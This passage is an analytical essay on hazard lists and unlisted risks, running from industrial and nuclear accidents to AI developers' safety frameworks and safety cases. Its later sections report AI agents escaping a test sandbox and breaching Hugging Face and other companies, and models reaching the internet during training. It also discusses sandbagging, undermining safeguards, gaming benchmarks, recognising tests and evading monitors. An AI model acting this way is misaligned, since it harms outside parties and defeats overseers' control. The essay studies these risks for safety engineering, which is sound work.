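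Buncefield also had an assessed worst case, a fire in a single tank. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the emergency preparedness for, response to and recovery from incidents* (2007) points out that the real event exceeded it. An engineer who relies on a worst case should therefore state which quantity it is worst for and ask what else could make an accident hard to control.

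### Treating the symptoms

*Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that, before Three Mile Island, operators had to diagnose an accident to choose the right procedure. A wrong diagnosis could lead them to the wrong instructions, and a new kind of accident might have no instructions. Procedures written after Three Mile Island relied more on symptoms, such as a falling water level or a rising temperature.

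Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation*, organised the operator's work around "safety functions", groups of actions that prevent the core from melting or limit the release of radiation. This is a good way to make the list shorter. Even after shutdown, a reactor's fuel produces heat, and it warms up whenever

heat produced > heat removed.

Operators can see that the core needs more cooling and start another pump without knowing which part has failed.

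The response must still suit every accident that produces the symptom. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report for American regulators, warns that different accidents can have similar symptoms, which may lead to an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. Similarly, closing the valve on the tank's fill line stops only some overflows. Opening a drain to a large empty tank would help whether the fuel came from the pump or the hose or was expanding in the heat, provided the drain could carry it away fast enough.

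The report proposes checking the procedures against possible accident sequences. The list of causes will be incomplete, but it is still useful here because each sequence tests a response meant to work for the others too. If the response fails for one listed accident, the engineers know they have described the symptom too broadly or chosen the wrong remedy.

Operators also need to see the symptoms. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. A symptom-based procedure gives little protection against a cause that also makes the instruments give false readings or cuts off their power.

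### Portable pumps and generators

In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami more than twice as high as the designers had allowed for flooded almost all its backup generators. Several control rooms lost most of their instruments, and three reactors melted down. The plant had plenty of spare generator capacity, but many of the generators stood in low-lying areas that flooded together. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and supplied reactors 5 and 6.

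The American nuclear industry responded with a strategy called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Plants first use their installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in more from regional centres. The NRC now requires plants to plan for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to the water that carries away their heat. Planners start from that damaged state, so they do not need to predict what will cause it.

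Planners still need to protect the portable equipment from whatever hits the plant. To decide where to store it, they have to consider particular hazards such as earthquakes, floods and extreme temperatures, so they again need a list of causes. Equipment stored hundreds of kilometres away is much less likely to be hit by the same event, even one nobody listed, but it takes time to arrive, and roads may be blocked.

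The plans also generally rely on the plant's own batteries for the first hours. Flooding disabled the batteries for some of Fukushima's reactors. FLEX improves on preparing for one flood height at a time, but it protects against an unlisted cause only if staff can reach and connect the equipment before the fuel overheats.

### How many layers are enough?

When no single protection is good enough, engineers use several, one behind another, an approach called defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) claims that defence in depth, "properly applied", keeps failures at one or more levels from endangering the next. That qualification matters because several levels can fail in the same accident. At Buncefield, petrol or firewater got past the tanks, bunds and site drainage, and three alarms on one tank depended on the same gauge. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation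 of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* acknowledges that Fukushima raised similar questions about the approach.

In a paper attached to the Advisory Committee's 1999 letter, Sorensen and colleagues describe two views of how much defence in depth a reactor needs. Structuralists repeatedly ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" They require certain protections, such as a containment and emergency plans, however unlikely an accident seems. Rationalists start with numerical targets, calculate whether the plant meets them, and then add protection to compensate for uncertainty in the calculation, including anything the analysts may have left out.

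The views can lead to very different designs. The Advisory Committee notes that a rationalist might conceivably approve a reactor without a containment. To see how, let p be the yearly rate of severe core damage from listed causes, u the rate from unlisted causes, and f the fraction of these accidents in which the containment fails. Then

rate of large releases = (p + u) × f.

Suppose the target is one large release in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year, and the calculated core damage rate p is 10⁻⁶. Without a containment, f is 1, so the calculated release rate is also 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the target. But if unlisted causes add 2 × 10⁻⁵, the true rate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target. A containment that fails in one accident out of ten reduces this to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶.

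This is a strong argument for the structuralists, because the containment reduces the risk from unlisted causes without anyone having to estimate u. The argument depends on the containment working as well against unlisted causes as against listed ones. If every unlisted cause bypassed the containment, as the burst low-pressure pipe does, the release rate would be about 2.01 × 10⁻⁵, and the containment would make almost no difference.

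Structuralists have trouble knowing when to stop adding barriers, since they can ask what happens if any barrier fails, including one they have just added. The Advisory Committee wrote its letter because people had made "seemingly arbitrary" appeals to defence in depth to resist changes that risk analyses supported. It wanted a justification for each extra protection, as quantitative as possible. But rationalists also have to judge the part of u that nobody can calculate, which is the completeness uncertainty in a fault tree. Sorensen and colleagues concede that neither view has a reliable way to tell when there is enough defence in depth.

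For the interim, the paper proposes keeping the structuralist view for the main lines of defence and using the rationalist view for details. Engineers would still use their judgement to add barriers against effects that the models omit, such as smoke from a fire. This is sensible, since a few broad barriers can cover many unknown causes, while duplicating every valve is expensive. The paper also predicts that the rationalist view will eventually provide the stronger foundation, once risk models can handle most of the phenomena that matter. It is hard to see how anyone would know when the models had reached that point, because phenomena that nobody has recognised can't be counted.

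### Open roads

Listing the damaging states, or finding a protection that works in all of them, is much harder for a self-driving car than for a reactor. The car can meet almost anything on a public road, while the reactor has a known amount of fuel and stands behind a fence.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car's automated functions are inadequate even though nothing has broken. A camera might work perfectly while the software mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

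Naming the unknown hazardous scenarios is an improvement on treating them as absent. But developers cannot design a specific control for a scenario until they find it, so much of the evidence about the others has to be statistical. Suppose a car drives n kilometres without a hazardous event, and such events occur independently at a constant rate λ. The largest rate that this result leaves plausible at the 95% confidence level satisfies

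e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n.

After a million kilometres, the limit is about three events per million kilometres. The calculation does not use a list of scenarios, but the result applies only if future roads, weather and software resemble those in the test.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products (third edition, 2023), calls for developers to keep checking after launch. As in Wagner and Carlan's framework, developers attach measurements to the claims in their safety case. They might count how often a car brakes sharply for an object it failed to predict. The count can include surprises that nobody has named, as long as the car or a person detects them, but it does not protect the person involved in the first serious one.

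A general protection would be to stop whenever something unexpected is ahead. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time r and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = v × r + v²/(2a).

At 50 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 26 metres. If the car always keeps that much clear road in view, it can avoid a stationary obstacle without knowing what it is. But the car has no equivalent of a bund that will hold whatever happens. Fog may hide the obstacle from both the ordinary driving software and the emergency brakes, a cyclist can enter the clear space from the side, and stopping is itself dangerous on a railway crossing.

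Developers can reduce the problem by restricting the conditions in which the car operates, called its operational design domain. They might exclude snow, night driving and motorways. This removes the hazards specific to those conditions, if the car can reliably recognise the conditions and leave safely when they begin. Unlisted hazards can still occur on a dry city street at noon. The developers also choose which conditions to name, so a domain defined by weather, road type and time of day may not account for a parade.

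Unlike a ban on driving in snow, a speed limit protects people from unlisted causes, as long as the limit itself holds. Halving a car's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and shortens its stopping distance, whether the obstacle is a parked van or an object nobody anticipated. This resembles Kletz's idea of keeping less of what can do harm. Even a slow car can kill a pedestrian, though, and on a fast road its low speed may cause someone else to crash into it.

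## Hazard lists in the safety documents of AI developers

A self-driving car performs one task, but the most capable AI models write software, answer medical questions and work for hours on a computer with little supervision. Several of their developers publish documents listing the risks that could delay a release. These lists are short, with three and four main entries in OpenAI's two current lists, while one of MacGregor's HAZOPs, for a single coking unit, contained 688 causes. Leveson and Thomas would probably not object to the length, since they recommend a handful of broad hazards that people can check for gaps. The length matters less than how a company decides which risks to list and what it does about risks it hasn't listed.

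### Two lists from one company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out or assisting cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research ("AI self-improvement"). Before a major release, OpenAI tests whether the model has reached a threshold in any of the three. At the "High" threshold, the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", the model could cause severe harm in a way that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development.

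A second tier contains five Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way. They are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, "sandbagging" (doing worse on a test than in real use), and undermining safeguards.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another document to explain how it complies with Californian law and the EU's code of practice, while keeping the earlier framework as the foundation of its own approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a different list:

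| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main entries | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
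| Adding a risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leaders decide | Senior staff propose, the legal department oversees, and two boards review material changes |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk from any High capability | The remaining risk must be acceptable in each category |
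| A risk not on the list | No required test or threshold | No required test or threshold |

Harmful manipulation appears on only one of the lists. An earlier version of the Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in 2025 because such risks did not fit its criteria. Someone who applied the closed-world rule to the framework would conclude that manipulation is not a serious risk, although OpenAI lists it as one elsewhere. The lists reasonably differ because OpenAI wrote them for different purposes and with different ideas of how bad a harm must be to be included, so neither list records everything OpenAI worries about.

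Even a listed risk may have no settled test. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and says the same of its tiers for loss of control, except for self-improvement. The Nimrod's hot duct similarly had an entry in the hazard log but no classification. To its credit, OpenAI states the gap openly, which BAE Systems did not do.

### Five conditions for a place on the list

To become a Tracked Category, a risk must meet all five of OpenAI's conditions:

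1. Someone can identify a causal path by which the capability leads to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. Nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

A risk must meet all of these conditions to be on the main list. Suppose hospitals came to rely on a model that made their staff slightly worse at noticing errors. Thousands of patients might die over ten years, but hospitals could retrain their staff, so the risk might fail the fifth condition. OpenAI could still address the risk through its other safety work, which also covers less severe harms.

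The first two conditions matter most for unlisted hazards. A risk with no known causal path cannot be listed, and one that nobody can measure must stay off the list until someone can. OpenAI, for example, moved nuclear weapons to the Research Categories because, it explained, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and it did not claim that a nuclear explosion would be less severe than a cyberattack.

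The conditions are a sensible way to decide what to test first, because no company can test for everything. They are much weaker support for a claim that the list is complete. OpenAI writes that it believes "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm, but it doesn't argue that there are exactly three, or that its staff have found them all.

Two of the Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, are potential common causes of failure. A model that hides its abilities during tests could make the results wrong for all three tracked risks, and a model that interferes with its monitors could defeat several safeguards at once. OpenAI says that if it discovers a tendency to undermine safeguards in a model with High capabilities, the argument for the safeguards must hold up despite that tendency. This is a good rule, but it doesn't cover tendencies that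 haven't been discovered.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on regular written assessments. It introduced the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July and contains recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and rules for Risk Reports, including how to choose external reviewers and what their reviews should contain (Anthropic, 2026).

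Fixed thresholds give nobody a particular reason to point out a risk that a report omits, but an external reviewer can do so. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer looks for missing risks or only checks those listed. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved the safety case without reading the reports.

Anthropic also revises its policy often. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, six weeks before version 3.4, while OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework. Each revision lets the company add a risk, but only if someone has identified it.

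The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company derives the levels by studying paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capability a model would need for each. If this is done well, a model below a level is safe with respect to the corresponding path, but there are no levels for paths that nobody studied.

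The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a search for unlisted risks. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the same four. Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks from each model, using sources such as incident reports. They can release the model only if they judge the identified risks acceptable.

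The extra search is an advantage over a fixed list. But once the search ends, the release decision is about the risks it found, just as a HAZOP team's decisions are about the deviations in its minutes.

### How a release decision treats an unlisted risk

A new model with a dangerous ability outside OpenAI's Tracked Categories could go through OpenAI's pre-release process without anyone testing for that ability. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests for the tracked capabilities and compiles the results for its Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below the warning levels, the group may conclude that the model has no High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. A tester might notice the untracked ability by chance, and the report to the group can include noteworthy observations, but these are meant to help interpret the test results.

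If a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI writes a report that matches each identified route to severe harm with the safeguards against it. OpenAI says it can justify the safeguards by showing that they address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. This standard has the same weakness as Kelly's safety-case trap, because a team that knows of fewer routes has to show less. The word "known" keeps the claim from overstating what the safeguards cover, but OpenAI then needs a separate argument that the unknown routes don't matter much.

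OpenAI is more cautious about risks already on its lists. It treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

This is an open-world reading of the test results. OpenAI does not automatically conclude that a model can't help make a weapon just because nobody has shown that it can. In the same release decision, however, the company can make a closed-world assumption about risks outside the three listed categories, because a lack of evidence about those risks has no effect on the release and the company acts as if they were absent.

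OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a rule that could narrow this gap, though only for conditions OpenAI can foresee. The company must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail. These conditions are effectively defeaters. If OpenAI listed "the model behaves differently when many copies work together", for example, it would know to watch for something that none of the risk tiers mentions.

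### Applying older methods to AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe any systematic method for identifying hazards. OpenAI's more recent document refers to "a variety of structured processes" and lists sources they draw on, such as internal research, outside experts and government agencies, but does not name any of the processes. Unlike a reader of a full HAZOP record, a reader of the framework cannot check which combinations the advisers considered, though good advisers may well produce a good list.

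In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied two older methods, FMEA and STPA, to models that generate images from text. They examined how people prepare the data, combine the image model with other models, and use the result. They found functional, social and ethical hazards, including some that came from interactions between models, users and development teams. A list of what the model itself can do would tend to miss these interaction hazards. The study is good evidence that the methods can produce useful entries for AI systems, but it doesn't estimate how many hazards the methods missed.

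HAZOP is harder to adapt because it looks for deviations from a design intention. The designer of the tank's fill line can specify a flow of 200 litres a minute, but developers train a pedestrian detector on examples and never write down exactly what it should do with each image. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes this as a challenge for classical safety engineering and proposes a HAZOP for the cameras and software a vehicle uses to perceive the road.

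Their solution is to compare the vehicle's internal picture of the road with the road itself. A significant difference is a "hazardous internal system state". If the software reports clear road where a person is standing, the steering system may work perfectly and the car may still hit the person, because the steering system has no other picture to check against. The analysts can define this difference without explaining how the software made the mistake, so one entry covers bad lighting, unusual clothing and causes that nobody has found.

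Molloy and McDermid start from a list of hazards already identified for the whole vehicle and look for the ways perception could cause them. Their method doesn't test whether the list is complete. They illustrate the method with a partial analysis of an automated lane-keeping system, which shows that engineers can use it but not how much a full analysis would miss.

A general-purpose model is even harder to analyze than a car's perception. Analysts can check what a car perceives against the actual road, but no single standard defines the right response to every request a model receives. They can make progress by analyzing a narrower activity with a clear purpose, such as one test of one model.

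### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, and a sandbox is an isolated environment for running it.) An unreleased model carried out the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the model was trying to complete a task at the time.

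OpenAI's published lists had named some parts of this event but not others:

| Part of the event | Nearest entry in the published lists |
|---|---|
| The agents escaped from the sandbox | Named in both documents |
| They attacked another company without a malicious user | Named in general terms, for much greater harm |
| More than one agent was involved | Not named; the nearest entry is collusion with a model that oversees them |
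| It happened during a test | Named mainly for models at the Critical threshold |

The escape was the clearest match to a hazard OpenAI had already listed. In 2025, OpenAI warned that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control "all other risks", and it gave an attempt to escape a container as an example of evidence that a model does not follow instructions reliably. In May 2026, OpenAI stated that it ran its models in sandboxes with restricted outside connections by default. It listed this measure under protecting its own systems from insiders, and the measure did not prevent the escape.

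The involvement of several agents is a better example of a missing entry. OpenAI's safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, mostly concern what "the model" might do. The same vocabulary could have described a group of agents, so this was the simpler kind of omission, like the hose delivery.

To find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons, with the best available tools. Like maintenance on the fuel tank with the float switch tied up, this testing takes place with a safeguard disabled. The framework treats tests mainly as a source of evidence for the release decision. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capabilities, but OpenAI does not define that phrase,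 so it is unclear whether a cybersecurity test counts.

A HAZOP team that took the test as its node might have started from the intention "the agents attack only the targets provided". The guide words then suggest several deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| As well as | The agents attack the targets and also a real company |
| Other than | The agents attack a real company instead of the targets |
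| More | The agents reach more computers than the test requires |

This table is easy to fill in after the event. A team working beforehand would also have had to consider the deviations credible, and the Buncefield planners dismissed the possibility of a huge vapour cloud even though others had occurred. Still, the guide words lead almost directly to the entries, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities provides no such prompt.

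### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal. Infosecurity Magazine reports that three companies were affected.

The separation between a test and the outside world is not a capability of the model, so it fits poorly in a list of capability thresholds. Such a list might correctly record that a model can break into computers but omit whether the test network is connected to real ones. An STPA of the testing process could readily include such a connection, because "start the test" is an unsafe command when the model can reach real systems. The analysts would find this hazard only if they included the people who run tests in the diagram.

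The breaches were also far less serious than the catastrophes that Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent. Like the near-overflows in the tank owner's records, they can reveal an unlisted cause before it does serious damage, if someone notices them. Anthropic's disclosure followed another company's. A developer that relies on its incident record to find missing hazards needs to search old test logs as well as wait for complaints.

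### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused some work in which its models could run code or reach the internet. Until that work resumes, the pause protects against unlisted hazards as well as listed ones, because a test that nobody runs can't go wrong.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) links the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine also reports the pause and writes that OpenAI introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing. OpenAI also added controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.

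The new monitoring system could do more about unlisted hazards than the other changes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring, in which probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and further agents can examine the whole record before a person decides what to do. The system is meant to detect behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, which doesn't require identifying the cause.

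For monitoring to prevent harm, people must be able to stop the model in time:

time to alert + time to respond < time to harm.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied this attack, so a good result was to be expected. The replay also couldn't test whether the system would catch a live model, which might try to avoid the monitors.

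A separate incident in September was a fairer test. During training, a model reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was a new event, although a model had also reached the internet in the July escape. Neither result shows how often the monitors miss unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, and a review that starts after 18 minutes would be too late to prevent harm that takes only ten.

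The written framework changed more slowly. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold, and committed to halting development of any model that did until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

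OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It set out safeguards for the model but still referred readers to the 2025 framework. OpenAI had paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security standard, so it did not simply ignore its earlier commitment. But the safeguards appeared in an announcement about one model before they appeared in the general rules. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, although the posts cover a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

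OpenAI has meanwhile proposed checks at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that new capabilities make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes layers of protection for research, internal use and public release. By treating research as a separate stage to protect, it fills the gap that the July attack exposed.

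In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that figure. If OpenAI has 80 such incidents on record, it could sort them into types and use a Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. If eight types had occurred only once, that chance would be about 10%. The estimate would soon go out of date, because OpenAI keeps changing its models and safeguards.

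OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the largest training run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Of the company's changes, this is the most direct attempt to find unlisted hazards, since one stated purpose is to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

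The assessors will work with OpenAI's technical documents, training data and engineers. They need this access to understand the systems, but it could also lead them to share the company's blind spots, as two HAZOP teams may when they read the same drawings. OpenAI could reduce that risk by asking each assessing organisation to write its own list of hazards before it sees the company's. Comparing the lists would give a rough idea of how many hazards each had missed.

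## Whether an AI safety case can claim conservative coverage

Comparing the assessors' lists with OpenAI's would probably turn up some missing hazards, but the combined list could still be incomplete. To protect people from hazards that nobody listed, a developer needs conservative coverage, like the float switch that stops the tank's pump whatever the controller does. Developers can try to get it in four ways:

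1. Show that the system lacks the ability to cause the loss.
2. Limit what the system can do, whatever its reasons for trying.
3. Prove that the system stays safe in a mathematical model of the world.
4. Test the system enough to put a statistical limit on how often it causes harm.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case for current systems might argue that they are unable to cause harm, but that more capable systems will probably need other arguments, such as that their safeguards are effective.

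A hypothetical hospital gives a language model read-only access to patient records so that doctors can ask questions such as whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin. The hospital worries that the model might corrupt the records or give a doctor harmful advice.

### Lack of ability

The premises of an inability argument are that the loss requires a particular ability, that tests would have revealed that ability, and that the model will not gain it after the tests. If all three are true, the developer doesn't need to know what the model is trying to do or what mistakes it makes.

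The first premise works only if every way of causing the loss requires the same ability. Unless somebody gives it a password, a model that can't find and exploit a flaw in the hospital's software can't alter the records. Harmful advice requires no such ability, because any model that can write a sentence can write down the wrong dose.

The second premise resembles negation as failure, because testers try to bring out an ability, fail, and conclude that it is absent. That conclusion may be wrong if they used poor prompts or the model hid what it can do. Google DeepMind has nevertheless made an inability case for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Outside reviewers drew on that case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

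Recent findings rule out this approach for some models. OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the company can no longer argue that the model is incapable of a serious cyberattack. A hospital that used Astra could not assume that its permission system was too hard for the model to break.

Hazard lists are also less reliable for a model at this threshold, because it could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to severe harm, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A list of known pathways is therefore least trustworthy at the level where the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of causing severe harm.

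Inability arguments may still work for weaker models. The hospital doesn't need the most capable model on the market to answer its questions, so it could choose one that is poor at finding software flaws, much as the tank's owner could replace petrol with diesel. The hospital would then have to make sure the model stays poor at this, by testing again before any upgrade and before giving it new tools.

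### Limits on what the model can do

The hospital can make a stronger argument about its records. Let D be the records, and suppose that every request from the model goes through a permission system that carries out reads and refuses everything else. A read changes nothing, so

records after one request = D.

The same reasoning applies to each later request, so the records are still D after a million requests. The argument doesn't depend on what the model computes, so it holds even if the model makes a mistake, someone has hidden malicious instructions in a scanned letter, or the model is trying to deceive the hospital.

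The argument requires the permission system to be sound and to be the model's only route to the records. Either premise can fail:

| What goes wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| A query that looks like a read runs a stored program that writes | Use a database mode that blocks every write |
| The model shares an account with software that can write | Give the model its own account |
| A nurse pastes the model's mistaken summary into a record | Claim only that the model cannot alter a record by itself |
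| The model exploits a flaw in the database software | Give the model a copy of the records on a separate machine |

The last row shows that limits on actions often depend on inability too. A software barrier is guaranteed to hold only if the model cannot find a way through it. Keeping a separate copy of the records reduces this dependence. If data can move from the originals to the copy but not back, the originals would survive even if the model corrupted the copy. Doctors might still get wrong answers until the hospital replaced the copy.

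OpenAI now applies similar limits to training. The company considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and surrounds them with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a barrier that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. That seems right for a model with Critical cyber capabilities, because the barrier is a computer system that the model might attack.

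Read-only access does not protect patients from harmful advice. If a patient's penicillin allergy appears in an old letter and the model reports that no allergy is on record, the doctor may prescribe penicillin. The patient may then die, even though the model changed nothing in the records.

The limits also apply only to the hospital's installation, not to a stolen copy of the model run elsewhere. Westover (2026) similarly argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a company blocking dangerous releases does not stop someone from stealing a model, or the methods for making one, and using them without the company's safeguards.

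### Proof in a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in 2024, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. Let R be everything that can really happen, W everything that can happen in the world model, and S everything the specification allows. Then

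if R lies inside W, and W lies inside S, then R lies inside S.

A computer can sometimes check that W lies inside S, but the same kind of check cannot show that R lies inside W, because R concerns the real hospital. The claim that the world model leaves out nothing important is another completeness claim, and engineers need other evidence for it. They can make it easier to support by letting W include events that could never happen.

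Suppose the hospital later lets the assistant request doses from an infusion pump. A separate program rejects any dose above 10 milligrams per kilogram of the patient's recorded weight. Engineers could prove that the program enforces this limit for every request the assistant might make, without knowing how the assistant works.

Suppose a nurse weighs a 20-kilogram child in pounds and types 44 into the kilogram field. The program allows 440 milligrams, although the child should get no more than 200. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on a world model in which the recorded weight is correct.

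Engineers could widen the world model to allow for this error and cut the limit to about 4.5 milligrams per kilogram. A 20-kilogram child whose weight was entered correctly could then get only 91 milligrams. If the drug is an antibiotic, that dose might fail to stop a fatal infection. Conservative coverage requires errors in the analysis to add only harmless cases, but here the extra caution can cause a death. The tank's owner can usually leave the pump off until someone has found the problem, whereas a hospital often has no equally safe default. A bed with a built-in scale would be better because it makes the error less likely.

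It is harder still to prove that a system won't give harmful advice, because the verifier would need a formal definition that separates good medical advice from bad in every case, and nobody has one. Proof is most promising for narrow limits such as the pump's maximum dose.

### A statistical limit

Testing can address harmful advice because a specialist can often recognise a dangerous answer without knowing why the model gave it. Suppose specialists review 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find none that are dangerous. By the same calculation as for self-driving cars, the share of dangerous answers could be as high as about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. If doctors ask 100,000 questions a year, up to about 100 of the answers could be dangerous. Lowering that to one a year would require reviewing 300,000 answers and finding none that are dangerous.

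The tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI now recommends that tests match real tasks in length as well as kind.

Length can make a large difference. Suppose a model completes 1,000 tests of ten steps each without a dangerous action, which gives 10,000 safe steps. If every step carries the same independent risk, the 95% limit is 0.0003 per step. For a task of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one dangerous action could be as high as

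1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

For a ten-step task, the corresponding figure is 0.3%. Even the 26% is too low if the risk per step rises during a task, perhaps because the model keeps trying ways around an obstacle.

Conversations raise the same difficulty. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. For example, a user might gradually change the context until the model provides something it would have refused at first.

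A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a study of this problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks. If so, adding more benchmark questions would not help.

The hospital can partly avoid this problem by having specialists review a random sample of real answers after doctors have received them. The model has no test to recognise, because the specialists choose the sample later. But some patients may already have been harmed by the time a specialist notices a mistake. This may be tolerable for mistakes that doctors can correct, but not for a loss that must never happen.

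### A system that looks for gaps

Unlike a corroded valve in a refinery, a capable AI system may try one approach after another until something works, so the hazards it exposes are not a random sample of those the analysts missed.

Suppose the controls block 99% of the possible routes to a loss. A fault that follows one route at random has a 1% chance of getting through. If a system can try 300 routes, each with an independent 1% chance of being open, the probability that it finds at least one open route is

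1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

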